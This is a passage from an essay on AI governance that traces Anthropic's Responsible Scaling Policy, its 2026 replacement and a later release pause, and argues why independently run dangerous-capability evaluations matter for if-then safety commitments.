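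Søren is therefore right about easy tests if the people in charge release models by default. Companies mostly did so in 2025, which gave Open Philanthropy a good reason to want tests that could show a danger was present. Better easy tests would have been more useful to a government that made developers prove their models safe. Brewer and Lawsen's emphasis on showing that dangers are present thus assumes that companies decide and that models are released unless someone objects, but they never discuss this assumption.

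Easy tests also help a cautious regulator only while models fail them. Once nearly every new model passes, a rule that allows release only if the model fails the test would block nearly every release. Anthropic was in roughly this position a year after the call.

### What happened to if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months before Open Philanthropy's first call. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

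Measurement problems were already apparent in October 2024, about four months before the evaluations call opened, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The policy had also called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish that margin and relied on rough predictions, admitting that existing techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The second funding area of the 2025 call was largely about filling this gap.

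The policy did lead to action. Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it switched on the third level of safeguards for some of its models, including classifiers that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. This is the best evidence in favour of if-then commitments, because a company wrote down a condition, came close enough to it to worry, and did what it had promised.

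Higher thresholds proved harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling out that it had was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old one required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 has no such requirement. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. In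 April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though the policy no longer requires it to.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It said the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers" about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

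Brewer and Lawsen warned of something close to this a year earlier. Anthropic's account deserves some caution, since uncertain science is a convenient reason for a company to drop an expensive promise. But Anthropic reported problems with its tests well before it had a new policy to defend, and Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, also describes weak and misleading tests.

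Better tests would not have dealt with the other two reasons. One was that governments had moved slowly and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The other was that the safeguards for the highest levels were too demanding for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL-5, the top level in RAND's security scale, was not currently possible. So even an evaluation that everyone trusted could have triggered a promise that Anthropic was unable to keep.

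The old policy may have distorted the tests as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. If this is right, then under any such policy, the harsher the consequence of a test result, the less one should trust the company to run the test. This is a strong argument for the independent checking that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund in its 2025 call.

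Holden Karnofsky, whose list of tripwires Open Philanthropy had used to choose its target abilities, advocated the new policy. He had also written the report on if-then commitments that Brewer and Lawsen pointed readers to for background. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one of his original goals was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. He argues that this didn't need ironclad promises, because a company would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard.

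Others had understood the promise differently. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had told them the policy was an explicit commitment and that they should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz counts a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned.

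Karnofsky's version is too weak for the 2025 call's purpose. A worried person accepts an if-then commitment instead of a pause now because they expect the company to act when the threshold is reached. If the company will only be embarrassed by breaking the commitment, that person has given up the pause and gained very little.

The commitments also solved a narrower problem than the call implied. They reconcile people who disagree about timing, but they don't help a company that expects its rivals to continue after it stops, which was the reason Anthropic stressed most. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Only a promise that also binds rivals would solve that problem, and benchmarks can't provide one.

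Still, Anthropic is one of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. Companies do sometimes announce unwelcome results, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Parts of the approach have also become law. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. As Anthropic describes them, these laws require developers to write and disclose a plan, but not to stop at a particular score.

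By late 2026 Anthropic was looking beyond thresholds for individual models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it said in a roadmap of 19 October that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of development.

Six weeks later Anthropic did pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said no safety or security risk had prompted it. The company would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its weights. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI model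 in research on future ones.

So Anthropic paused even though it had given up its pledge to do so, and it paused without a threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". That leaves the decision to the judgement of whoever is looking, whereas an if-then commitment sets the condition for pausing in advance. The pause may have hurt Anthropic less than defenders of the old policy would have expected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, though it was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community.

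Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that cover the models companies use only internally. The person who wrote Open Philanthropy's launch post told Søren in 2025 that voluntary frameworks should not decide such matters in the long term. If Amodei's proposals become law, testers will need the work the 2025 call set out to fund, because it is no easier to measure whether a model has crossed a legal threshold than a voluntary one.
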